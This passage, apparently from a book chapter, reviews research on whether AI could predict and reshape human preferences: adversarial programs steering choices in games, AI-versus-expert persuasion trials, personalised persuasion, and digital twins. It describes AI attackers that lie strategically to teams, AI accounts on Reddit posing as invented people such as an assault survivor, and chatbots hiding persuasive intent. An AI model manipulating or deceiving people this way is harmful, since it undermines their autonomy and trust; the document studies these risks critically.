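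People can sometimes infer a hidden forecast from actions based on it. If an insurer turns down a driver after looking at his record, the driver can guess that the insurer expects him to crash, and he may drive more carefully to prove it wrong. A superintelligence that acts on its forecasts runs the same risk, but it could choose actions that reveal little. Ruth, for example, would not suspect a forecast behind a colleague's remark about Italian.

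Philosophers discussed announced predictions long before anyone worried about superintelligence. Izolda Takács traces the argument to papers Karl Popper published in 1950, in which he used Gödel's work in logic to argue that a predictor cannot fully predict itself. The British physicist Donald MacKay applied a related idea to human choice. His *Man as a Mechanism* (1960) discussed how scientists could study the brain and nervous system as a mechanism, much as they study the heart or lungs. He nevertheless held that a free choice has what he called logical indeterminacy.

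Suppose an observer knows the complete state of your brain and works out that you will choose porridge over prunes. The forecast describes a brain that has not heard it. If the observer tells you and you believe him, your brain changes, and the forecast may no longer apply. He could try to allow for that change, but the new forecast would then describe a brain that has already heard and believed it, and yours has not. MacKay concluded that until you have chosen, you are not bound to accept any forecast of your choice, even if onlookers could predict that choice perfectly well.

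MacKay thought that an observer who tried to allow for the effect of his own forecast would face an endless regress. The breakfast example suggests that this is too strong, because for three of the four people, some forecast remains true after it is announced. MacKay is still right that a person making up her mind cannot treat the answer as already fixed, even if someone else knows it. She therefore need not give up deciding, but onlookers can still predict her choice if they keep their forecasts to themselves.

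In the 1960s, Michael Scriven described a puzzle now known as the paradox of predictability, which has attracted new interest in recent years. In *The Paradox of Predictability*, Ismael (2016) thinks most people would say that they could adopt a policy of acting against any prediction they hear, and that nothing would stop them from carrying it out, even if the predictor knew all the laws of nature and the initial state of the universe. Takács concludes that an omniscient predictor cannot exist, but *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) argues that the paradox has no bearing on whether deterministic systems are predictable.

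The second position is more relevant to reshaping. A simple device wired to show red when it receives the message "green", and green when it receives "red", would defeat every forecast announced to it. An engineer with its circuit diagram could still predict it easily, as long as she kept her forecasts out of its input or knew which message it was about to receive. Similarly, a person's ability to defy announced forecasts is no evidence that she is unpredictable in a way that would protect her from a manipulator.

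### Steering people's choices in games

Researchers have tested the method of predicting, inverting and selecting on real people in simple games. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a neural network to predict people's choices from records of ordinary play. They then trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play against this model many thousands of times and rewarding it when the model made the choices they wanted. They then tested the adversary on new people recruited online. The networks that stood in for people were tiny, with between three and ten cells, according to the paper's supplement.

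In the first game, people repeatedly chose between a square on the left and one on the right, and saw a smiling face if their choice earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would earn a reward, and it tried to make people prefer one of them, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, so it could not simply reward the target more often. The researchers trained the model on data from 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others, who chose the target 70% of the time.

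The adversary did this largely by hiding rewards. It first rewarded the target several times in a row. Once a person had settled on the target, it assigned rewards to the other square, where she was unlikely to find them. Some people tended to return to the target after an unrewarded try at the other square, so the adversary placed a reward on the other square just after they had left it.

Dezfouli and colleagues compared the 70% with the 50% they would expect if people had no preference between the squares. That comparison probably overstates what the model contributed, because a cruder schedule can also shift choices. Dan and Loewenstein, who devised the game, simulated a player who followed a known learning rule in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019). A fixed schedule based on general principles, with no precise model of the player, led the simulated player to choose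 the target 55% of the time. A schedule optimised for the correct rule raised this to 64%, but one optimised for the wrong rule reached only 53%. Dezfouli and colleagues found something similar when they swapped their adversaries. The one trained on people reached only 55% against a standard learning algorithm, and the one trained on that algorithm reached 58% against the model of people.

The second game tested self-control. People had to press the space bar when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The rare symbol appeared in a tenth of the 350 trials. The adversary controlled only the timing of the rare symbols, and it received no information about the person playing. The researchers trained the model on 770 people and tested the adversary on 139. The 139 people made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the rare symbols came at random.

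In the third game, which was about trust, a person received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could invest some of it with a trustee, played by the adversary. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the trustee chose how much to pay back. Dezfouli and colleagues trained the model on 232 people who had played against a trustee that repaid at random. They tested one adversary, built to earn as much as possible, on 209 people. It repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than the random trustee. They tested another, built to equalize the players' earnings, on 155 people, and it left a smaller gap than the random trustee did.

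These experiments show that even a crude model of people in general can help steer strangers. They do not show that anyone's preferences changed in the sense that matters for the strong form. People in the first game presumably wanted smiling faces as much at the end as at the start, but the adversary had changed their beliefs about where to find them. In the game of self-control, people made more mistakes by their own standards. The trust game comes closest to showing such a change, because how much people invest with someone depends partly on how they feel about him, but people who expect repayment will also invest more out of self-interest. By contrast, Sabour (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, measured shifts in how 233 people rated their options after talking to an AI.

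The success rates are also hard to generalize beyond the games. The limit of 25 rewards per square was meant to make the first task difficult. Without it, an adversary could have rewarded only the target and probably done much better. But the adversary also controlled every reward in the game, which nobody does in ordinary life.

More recent work has applied the method to groups and to benign purposes. *Learning to Lie* (2025) describes AI attackers that joined teams of people answering questions and lowered the teams' scores. The attackers planned when to give wrong answers by modeling how much the members trusted the AI and one another. A successful attacker has to be right often enough to keep the team listening, much as the greedy trustee had to repay at first. Nofshin (2025), in *Human Models for Planning Behavioral Interventions with Reinforcement Learning*, uses small, interpretable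 models of a person to plan help for people who keep acting against their own long-term goals. The steps are the same as in an attack, but the goal is one the person has stated.

An AI can get better at a task without getting better at predicting people. *S1CogBench* (2026) tested AI models on psychologists' decision tasks, both as players and as predictors of human players. On one task, Nox, the most accurate player among the open models, predicted people's choices worse than uniform guessing did. The best open predictor, Minitaur, typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of about 26%, compared with 25% for guessing. A superintelligence would presumably predict much better, but it would have to learn how people make decisions in addition to learning how to make good ones.

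### What a better model cannot supply

Some systems are so sensitive to small differences that no realistic measurement allows a long forecast. *The Structure of Opacity* recounts an example from the physicist Michael Berry, in which even ideal billiard balls become unpredictable after six or seven collisions unless the forecaster accounts for the gravity of the people standing near the table. Errors in these systems grow exponentially. If an error doubles every hour, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten hours.

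Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaos in the brain may limit what even an unboundedly intelligent machine could do to us. Individual neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and a person is harder to manipulate if a superintelligence can't predict how she will respond. They add that nobody knows whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic, or whether tiny uncertainties in it grow large enough to affect behaviour.

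Even if they do, a manipulator may not need the details. It can be easy to predict that a man will buy coffee on about four mornings in five, even when it is impossible to predict which ones. Deep preferences may be even easier to predict. We don't need to know anything about a woman's neurons to be confident that, after thirty years as a vegetarian, she will refuse a steak tomorrow.

A manipulator can also recover from failed steps. Suppose a plan to reshape someone's preferences has 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of working. If a single failure ruins the plan, it succeeds 36% of the time. If the manipulator can notice each failure and retry that step once with the same chance of success, the plan succeeds 95% of the time. The adversary in the game with two squares did something like this by increasing the rewards on the target whenever a player strayed. Unpredictability protects people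 best when a failed step cannot be repeated, for example because the failure makes them suspicious.

Another difficulty is that reshaping takes a person into situations where nobody has observed her. Dezfouli and colleagues trained their models on ordinary play, and they warn that an adversary can push people into unusual states where the model predicts poorly. In the game with two squares, the adversary got the model to choose the target 76% of the time, but real people only 70% of the time, although differences between the two groups of people may explain some of the gap. The problem would be worse for the strong form of the claim. A father's letters may show how he behaves as a devoted parent, but they contain no record of him halfway to preferring never to see his children. A superintelligence would have to infer how he would behave then from other people or from a theory of the mind,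 or discover it along the way.

Finally, a machine could understand a person without being able to predict her surroundings. It could know exactly how Ruth responds to rain but not whether it will rain three weeks from now, since, as Heninger and Johnson note, detailed weather forecasts become useless after about ten days. Her surroundings also include other people. To predict what Ruth's sister will say to her at dinner, the machine would need a model of the sister and of whoever the sister has been talking to. A machine that chose Ruth's news, carried her messages and drove her car would have less to predict, because it would set many of the conditions itself.

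## Experiments in which AI systems persuade people

The adversary in the game with two squares changed people's choices without saying anything to them. Researchers have also run many trials in which an AI system talks with a person and tries to persuade them of a view. These trials show how much an AI can change people's minds by giving reasons. Some also gave the AI information about the person, so they partly test the premise that knowing someone better makes them easier to change.

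### AI systems against skilled human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding comparison of AI and human persuaders. It reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade, and the plan for each was registered before data collection. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a proposal about British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI system or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics.

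The researchers told six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to argue using facts and evidence. The table shows how many points each group of humans moved people's ratings relative to the control group, and how many more points the AI systems moved them.

| Human persuaders | Number | Points moved | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
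| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Even so, no human in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

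The researchers then tried to close the gap by coaching the debaters. Forty-three of them returned and spent eight hours with a tool that let them argue with the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards, the debaters moved people one point further than before, a difference that could easily be chance. Compared only with AI conversations from the same experiment, they trailed the AI by 4.1 points, down from 6.0.

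Limiting the AI's message length and speed made more difference. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage came from the number of claims it made. An unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and a constrained one about 12. Across 13 groups of persuaders, both human and AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how much they persuaded people. When the researchers counted only accurate claims, the figure fell to 75%. People were also poor at noticing false claims. Those whose partner made more of them were hardly more likely to feel that the partner had lied or made things up.

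This evidence is strong, but it doesn't show how the persuasion works. Each claim may persuade people a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. People may also take a large number of arguments as a sign that the case is good.

If persuasion depends on volume, a superintelligence may have less room to improve than its intelligence suggests. Someone who reads 240 words a minute already needs more than a minute for a 294-word message, so she would never read most of what an AI produced if it wrote ten times as much. Larger models may also bring only modest gains. In an earlier set of experiments, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) estimated that a model trained with a hundred times the computing power of the leading models of the time would move people about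 3.2 points further. They found a slightly larger difference, 3.5 points, between two versions of the same model that the developer had trained differently after the initial stage. We can't infer much from either figure about a mind that could invent new methods of persuasion.

The fourth experiment in the 2026 series measured behaviour. People received a £1 bonus, talked for about ten minutes with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, and could then give any part of the bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers worked for a firm that had spent seven years raising money for that charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

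### What remained months later

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the same people again in September 2026. After a median of ten months, 2,782 people from the first three experiments re-rated the proposals they had discussed. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. People from the donation experiment received a new £1 about four and a half months after their conversations, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up.

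In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after one month. The comparison is rough because those experiments used different models and participants, but it suggests that persuasion fades quickly at first and more slowly later.

Someone can change how she rates a policy without changing what she prefers for its own sake. Suppose a woman who cares about children's safety and about getting to work on time rates a proposal for lower speed limits in towns at 30. An AI gives her many statistics on road injuries, and she raises her rating to 43. She may care about both as much as before, but now believe that lower limits would prevent more injuries than she had thought. Ten months later she has forgotten most of the statistics and rates the proposal at 32.

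The trials recorded only the ratings, so they cannot prove that people changed their beliefs rather than their values. But the AI systems argued mainly with factual claims, and ratings shifted more in the groups where the systems made more claims, as we would expect if people were changing their beliefs. The fading of the effect also fits this explanation, although a new value can fade too.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) comes nearer to testing a change in values. In its experiment, a chatbot encouraged people to judge conduct more leniently. The 47 participants became markedly more lenient and were still so two weeks later, while their judgements in a control condition stayed the same. The sample was small and the follow-up short. Moral judgements also depend partly on factual beliefs, such as how much harm an act does, so the participants'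 values may not have changed as much as their judgements did.

It is little comfort that a persuasive effect fades if the persuader needs only one decision. Most of the people who gave part of their bonus to Save the Children presumably never got the money back, even though the conversation had no detectable effect on what they gave months later. CelestAI needs a person to agree to uploading only once, so making her willing for fifteen minutes would be enough, even if she would otherwise have been unwilling again a few months later.

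### Weeks of exposure

A persuader could also talk to the same person repeatedly. If the 1.9 points left after ten months never faded further, and each new conversation had the same lasting effect, it would take about 26 conversations to move someone 50 points. The true number could be higher, because later conversations would have fewer new arguments to offer, or lower, because a persuader who returned every week would not have to wait for earlier effects to fade. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations among the open questions.

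Trials lasting several weeks have mostly studied companionship and support. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a trial in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Emotional support from the AI shifted their preferences even when they had not chosen it. The shift was presumably in where they would turn for support, a preference that can develop through familiarity without anyone arguing for it.

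Other results suggest that a few weeks of conversation do not change people much. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reviews earlier work, including a four-week trial in which people who used ChatGPT became slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with others. In another study, 118 people had seven short conversations with a chatbot called Mitsuku over three weeks, and they liked it less over time. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a study in which giving the AI access to previous conversations made people more likely to see it as a friend than as a tool, but did not affect how appealing they found it or their social and emotional health.

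Experiments on social media feeds can test whether arranging a person's circumstances changes their views. In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of the social network X to see posts either chronologically or in the order chosen by the company's algorithm for seven weeks. People who switched to the algorithm became more conservative on some questions, including which policy issues should take priority. People who switched away from it did not move back by a comparable amount, likely because the algorithm had led them to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. An influence can thus outlast its source if it makes a lasting change to someone's surroundings. However, the algorithm did not significantly change which party people identified with.

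None of these trials had an AI spend weeks trying to change one chosen preference in one person, adjusting its approach whenever she resisted. A superintelligence trying to make a vegetarian prefer steak would presumably do this.

### How much it helps to know the person

In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments with 76,977 people, giving a chatbot personal information made it only slightly more persuasive. This matters for the strong form of the claim, which assumes that a superintelligence would know the person fully. If such knowledge is a large advantage, some of it should already help a chatbot persuade. The researchers tried three methods. They gave the AI the person's initial rating and explanation of it; they trained models on past conversations together with this information and nine further facts, such as age and party; and they used a second model, trained on all of this,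 to choose the reply most likely to persuade the person. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point in any experiment. Telling the AI to argue with facts, rather than simply to be persuasive, added about 2.3 points.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people take part in short online debates against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the answers to a short survey about the person they were debating. Debating GPT-4 with these answers raised the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent by 81%, compared with debating a human without them. This figure is often cited in discussions of AI persuasion. If half of those who debated a human without the answers ended up above some level of agreement, an 81% rise in the odds would mean that about 64%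 of those who debated GPT-4 with the answers did.

But the 81% figure combines the effect of debating GPT-4 with the effect of the personal information. Isolating the effect of the information requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. The original article reported that this difference was statistically significant, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports a calculation error and withdraws that conclusion. The information raised the odds by an estimated 49%, with a plausible range from a 3% reduction to a 128% increase, so it may have helped a lot or not at all. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) mistakenly cites the 81% as the gain over a persuader without personal data.

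Smaller trials have had mixed results. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that messages ChatGPT tailored to people's psychological profiles influenced them more than generic messages did. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) reports that Argyle and colleagues found only modest gains over a well-written generic message.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments in which people divided ten cents between themselves and six charities, each represented by a short appeal. In the first, tailored appeals raised no more than generic ones. In the second, tailored appeals attracted 13.7% of the money on average, compared with 11.1% for generic ones. Every participant also saw appeals tailored to someone quite different. For example, an older, religious right-winger might see an appeal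 written for a young, secular left-winger. These mismatched appeals raised less money in the first experiment, so a persuader who misjudges someone may do worse than one who knows nothing about them.

Even correct information about a person may make a chatbot less persuasive. Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025), in *Tailored Truths*, found that a chatbot given a description of its opponent moved people by 0.48 points on a seven-point scale, while the same chatbot without one moved them by 0.78. The personalised chatbot used much of its space to sympathise with people and restate their opinions, which left less room for facts. With only 33 participants, the difference could be due to chance. A version that combined personal information with invented statistics, and planned its replies using several cooperating AI agents, moved people by 1.15 points, but we cannot tell from the experiment which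 of these features helped.

Pooled results do not settle the question either. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared AI with human persuaders and found no overall difference in persuasiveness. Only one of the seven, the debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues, personalised the AI's arguments.

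All these trials used little personal data. Salvi and colleagues gave GPT-4 six facts about each person, such as age, education and political affiliation. Timm and colleagues gave their model five facts and the results of a ten-question personality test. Caffier and colleagues sorted people into 24 groups by age, sex, politics and religiosity. If the adults of the United States were divided equally into 24 groups, each would contain more than ten million people, so an appeal written for one of these groups is hardly personal. Even without such data, a chatbot learns about the person from what she says during the conversation.

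More importantly, facts such as a person's age and politics may be the wrong sort of knowledge. A survey would record these about Ruth, but not that she signs up for evening classes only when she has slept well. The machine in that example succeeded because it knew how she would respond to each set of conditions. No trial has given a persuader that kind of knowledge about a person's deep preferences. The small effects of personalisation therefore do not refute the premise that full knowledge would help, but they give us little reason to believe it.

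*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 24 people wearing virtual reality headsets each had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against an opinion they held. In half of the conversations, the headset sent measurements of the person's heart rate and pupils to the chatbot after each exchange, either secretly or openly. People moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and in 12 of 46 without them.

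That is a striking difference for such crude signals, but when the chatbot received the measurements, it was also told to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. It then asked fewer questions and made more statements. A more assertive chatbot might have done as well without the measurements. To test this, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with a group in which the chatbot received the instruction but no measurements.

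### The experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested personalised AI persuasion on people who did not know they were in an experiment. They posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The comments came from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary users. On the forum, users who change their minds award a "delta" to the comment that persuaded them.

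The AI wrote three kinds of comment. For generic comments, it saw only the post it was answering. For personalised ones, another model first read the user's past posts and guessed their sex, age, ethnicity, location and politics, and the AI used these guesses, right or wrong, to shape its argument. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that deltas went to about 18% of the personalised comments, 17% of the generic ones, 9% of the third kind and roughly 3% of human comments.

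If these figures are right, the AI achieved nearly all of its success without using personal profiles. But no journal has reviewed them, and the researchers decided not to publish the paper after the forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. The comparison with humans is also imprecise, because many human commenters write only a line or two, whereas the AI wrote a full argument every time. The people who posted had also asked strangers to change their minds, so they were probably easier to persuade than most.

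The moderators objected that their users had never agreed to take part and that the forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI comments. They also objected to false identities. One account posed as a survivor of sexual assault, another as a trauma counsellor, and a third as a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. The researchers replied that disclosing the use of AI would have ruined the experiment, and that a member of the team had checked every comment before posting it. Yet they had falsely told the model that built the profiles that the users had given informed consent. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to obey the platform's rules. By the time the moderators made the experiment public, the university had given the lead researcher a formal warning.

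People who post on the forum have consented to some kind of persuasion. A user who invites arguments about immigration has agreed to hear them, but she expects them to come from another person who has read her post and disagrees with it. She has not agreed to let a program read years of her posts, estimate her age and politics, and reply while posing as an invented person. Her general consent to argument does not cover this, just as a patient's consent to one operation does not cover a second.

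### Whether the influence would survive disclosure

A practical way to separate the Reddit comments from honest argument is to ask whether a user's reason for changing her mind would still hold after she learned that an AI wrote the comment. A sound point about immigration statistics would still be sound. But if she changed her mind because a survivor of assault had told her what it was like, she loses that reason when she learns there was no survivor. Part of the false identity's effect depended on a mistake, as with Albert's second presentation.

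The experiments suggest that knowing about the AI, or about its purpose, does not protect people much. Hackenburg and colleagues note that researchers have not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes the messages less persuasive. In the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, about three-quarters of the people who faced GPT-4 recognised it as an AI, and people who thought they were debating an AI moved further towards their opponent than those who thought they were debating a human. They may have been more willing to concede to a machine, or they may have concluded that their opponent was an AI because the arguments that won them over seemed too good to be human.

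*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested the effect of disclosure using a chatbot that promoted certain products. When the chatbot openly tried to persuade people, about 61% chose a promoted product. The share was 56% when the researchers warned people beforehand and labelled the products as sponsored, and 41% when they instructed the chatbot to hide its intentions. When offered cash instead, people who had chosen under persuasion valued their products at least as much as people who had chosen without it.

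Wei and colleagues told participants about the sensors halfway through the session. People then rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but there was no clear sign that they moved less towards its position. Because the announcement always came at the same point, fatigue or practice could explain the lower ratings.

In these warnings, the researchers told people that someone was trying to influence them, or that the chatbot could read their bodies, but did not explain how any particular argument was meant to work. The test suggested for Lars was whether he would refuse the influence once he understood it. To apply that test here, the researchers would have to show each person the profile the AI had used, the arguments it had considered and its reasons for choosing one, and then see how many people kept their new opinions.

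A person may keep a new opinion after learning how she acquired it because she has since found good reasons for it, or only because she has grown used to it, so the influence could still have been harmful. But if she drops the opinion as soon as she understands how she was influenced, she would almost certainly have refused the influence.

### Persuading people against their own interest

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They argued that persuasion tests tend not to account for what people give up by being persuaded. In some tests, people only had to say whether they believed something. In others, they could give a small bonus to charity, which many people do willingly.

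The prediction compares AI with human fraudsters, who already talk people out of their savings. It allows that AI could persuade some people to harm themselves, and would be wrong only if AI proved clearly better at this than fraudsters are.

The trials of 2026 are some evidence against the prediction. Claude raised more than three times as much extra money as professional fundraisers did, at some cost to the donors. But donors could lose at most £1, and the money went to a cause that most people approve of. People who give 40 pence to Save the Children are not acting against their interest in the sense that Narayanan and Kapoor meant. The shoppers in the sponsored conversations did not seem to act against their interest either, since they valued what they had chosen.

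One reason the prediction may hold is that people have more cause to check a claim when they could lose a lot by believing it. Someone who rates a speed limit in an online survey gains nothing by looking up the injury figures, but she would have good reason to pause and call her sister if an AI urged her to sign over her house. The AI's advantage in the experiments depended on a rapid flow of claims within a single conversation, and a pause would give her time to assess them.

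However, people in those experiments were poor at telling false claims from true ones, and an AI willing to lie could always make up more. The prediction also used trained humans as the standard, and AI has since clearly outperformed champion debaters and professional canvassers when little was at stake. That advantage could shrink as the stakes rise, but it seems unlikely to disappear entirely. Researchers cannot ethically test this by trying to talk volunteers out of their savings, so the best evidence may come from comparing how often real frauds succeed with and without AI.

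Even if the prediction is right, it does not rule out reshaping, because it concerns people who act against interests they still have. A devoted father would be acting against his interest if an AI talked him into moving away from his children. If the AI had first led him to prefer never seeing them, he would see no reason to resist moving.

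## Digital twins built from a person's words

In the persuasion trials, the AI rarely had more than a dozen facts about a person. Digital twins are models meant to answer as a particular person would, and researchers build them from much more information, such as hundreds of the person's answers to questions or a two-hour interview. Tests of these twins are the most direct evidence of how well a machine can model a person from her words.

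### How researchers make and score a twin

Researchers usually make a digital twin by pasting a person's words into a language model's prompt and telling the model to answer as that person, without any training. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) joined each user's Facebook posts into one document and told the model that this text alone defined its identity. They then gave it a personality questionnaire of 60 statements. For each statement, the model had to choose one of five replies, from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly", or decline if the text was too uninformative. Twelve replies went into the score for each of five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

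Other researchers prompt the model with an interview transcript or with the questions and answers from an earlier questionnaire. An interviewer can ask about things a person never posts about, and with a questionnaire, everyone answers the same questions.

To score a twin, researchers ask both the twin and the person the same new questions. They may count how often the two answers match, or measure how far apart they are on a rating scale. They may also calculate a correlation across people, which shows whether people who give higher answers tend to have twins that do too.

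### Interviews with a thousand people

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known twins. An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and their views on social issues. Twins built from these transcripts, which averaged about 6,500 words, then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. They gave the same answer as their human counterparts 69% of the time, compared with 27% for random guessing.

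People do not always agree with themselves, so the participants took the survey again two weeks later. They repeated their earlier answers 81% of the time. Articles about digital twins often quote a figure of 85%, which is the twins' 69% agreement with the participants divided by that 81%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the 85% is not the rate at which twins and people agreed.

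Much of the twins' accuracy also came from general patterns in how similar people tend to answer. Twins given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 71% on the same adjusted measure, so the interview added 14 points. The interview's content seems to have mattered more than the person's way of speaking, because twins built from a bullet-point summary scored 83%. Twins built from only a fifth of the transcript still scored 79%.

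The participants also played five economic games for real money, deciding, for example, how much to share with someone else. In these games, the interview did not significantly reduce the twins' average error. This is a notable weakness because what someone does with her own money is often better evidence of her preferences than what she says in a survey. Michael Bernstein, one of Park's co-authors, said in Scientific American's *I Gave My Personality to an AI Agent. Here’s What Happened Next* that two hours come nowhere near capturing a whole person but seem enough to get a sense of her attitudes.

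### Why high accuracy can hide the individual

Suppose 5% of the people in a town are vegetarians. A model that predicts everyone eats meat will be right about 95% of the town and wrong about every vegetarian. Its accuracy comes from the fact that most people in the town eat meat, so someone who wanted to change a particular vegetarian's preferences would learn nothing from it.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested whether twins do better than this. They used twins of 1,784 Americans, each built from the person's answers to more than 500 questions on topics such as personality, reasoning and economic choices. In 19 new studies, people and their twins answered the same questions on 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a certain article or apply for a certain job. Accuracy was measured as one minus the average gap between person and twin,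 as a fraction of the scale's range, so a one-point gap on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with answers drawn at random | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing, with the model's usual answers | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

A model that knew nothing about the person closed 28% of the gap between random answers and perfect agreement. Adding the 500 answers raised this to 32%, and the 14 demographic facts did almost as well. The correlation improved more, but a correlation of 0.2 means the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues compare this correlation to the one between height and intelligence.

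They also explain how correlation can improve while accuracy stays the same. For example, two people of similar background might rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built from demographic facts might both answer 3, while twins built from fuller data might answer 3 and 5. Each twin is one point out in both cases, but the second pair correctly shows which person feels less in control. That may be enough for an advertiser choosing whom to target, but not for someone who needs to know how either person feels.

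Park and colleagues had reported much higher correlations. According to Peng and colleagues, this is because Park's team calculated them across questions for each person, rather than across people for each question. Nearly everyone agrees more strongly with "I love my family" than with "I enjoy filling in tax forms", so a twin built without any information about a woman would still match her pattern of answers to those two statements. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found the same contrast with newer models. Correlations across questions were medium to large, but most correlations across people were below 0.30.

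Peng and colleagues found five distortions in their twins' answers. The twins' answers varied less than real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins relied on stereotypes, so a twin with all 500 of a person's answers usually responded more like a twin with only demographic facts than like the person. They were less accurate for people with less education or income, and for those with strong political views. They leaned towards certain opinions, such as trusting other people and accepting hiring by algorithm. They were also too rational and too well informed. Zhang and Ma give an example in which people estimate the number of countries in Africa after being given an irrelevant number, which normally pulls their estimates up or down. Several models almost always gave the correct answer, 54, whatever number came first.

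A persuader that relied on such a twin would know least about the people who differ most from their peers. It would also expect a person to reason better than she does, so it might overlook mistakes it could have exploited.

### Twins built from Facebook posts

Unlike Peng and colleagues, who had answers to hundreds of well-chosen questions, Di Cursi and colleagues built their twins only from Facebook posts. They studied 125 users with at least 25 posts each, whose texts averaged about 870 words, and compared each twin's scores for the five traits with the user's own. They also had the models complete the questionnaire without any text to test whether the posts helped.

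The posts helped in only some cases. On openness, which runs from 1 to 5, GPT-4 missed by 0.58 points on average without the posts and by 0.50 with them. Gemma, a smaller model, missed by 0.47 without them and by 0.49 with them. Both did better than the main baseline, which drew scores at random from a large survey and missed by 0.68. But that baseline is easy to beat, because if scores follow a bell curve, drawing one at random produces an average error 41% larger than always guessing the mean.

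GPT-4's errors also varied widely between users, which its average doesn't show. It missed by about 0.2 points for the quarter of users with the highest openness scores and by about 1.1 for the quarter with the lowest, which was worse than the random baseline. Most people in the sample scored high on openness, so a model that tended to give high scores would look accurate overall even if it misjudged people with low scores. Across the five traits, the models generally did best with people whose scores were near the middle.

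The researchers then gave the models each user's actual trait scores instead of the posts. The models only had to turn those scores back into suitable answers, but most did this unreliably for people with extreme scores. GPT-4 did it well for extraversion and neuroticism and less consistently for the other traits. So part of the problem is that models don't reliably act on even a correct description of a person.

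Longer texts did not reliably help either. The researchers fed GPT-4 the six longest texts a piece at a time, and its errors sometimes fell, sometimes rose and sometimes stayed about the same. Six texts are too few to show how much writing a twin needs, but the results are evidence against the assumption that every extra page makes a twin more like the writer.

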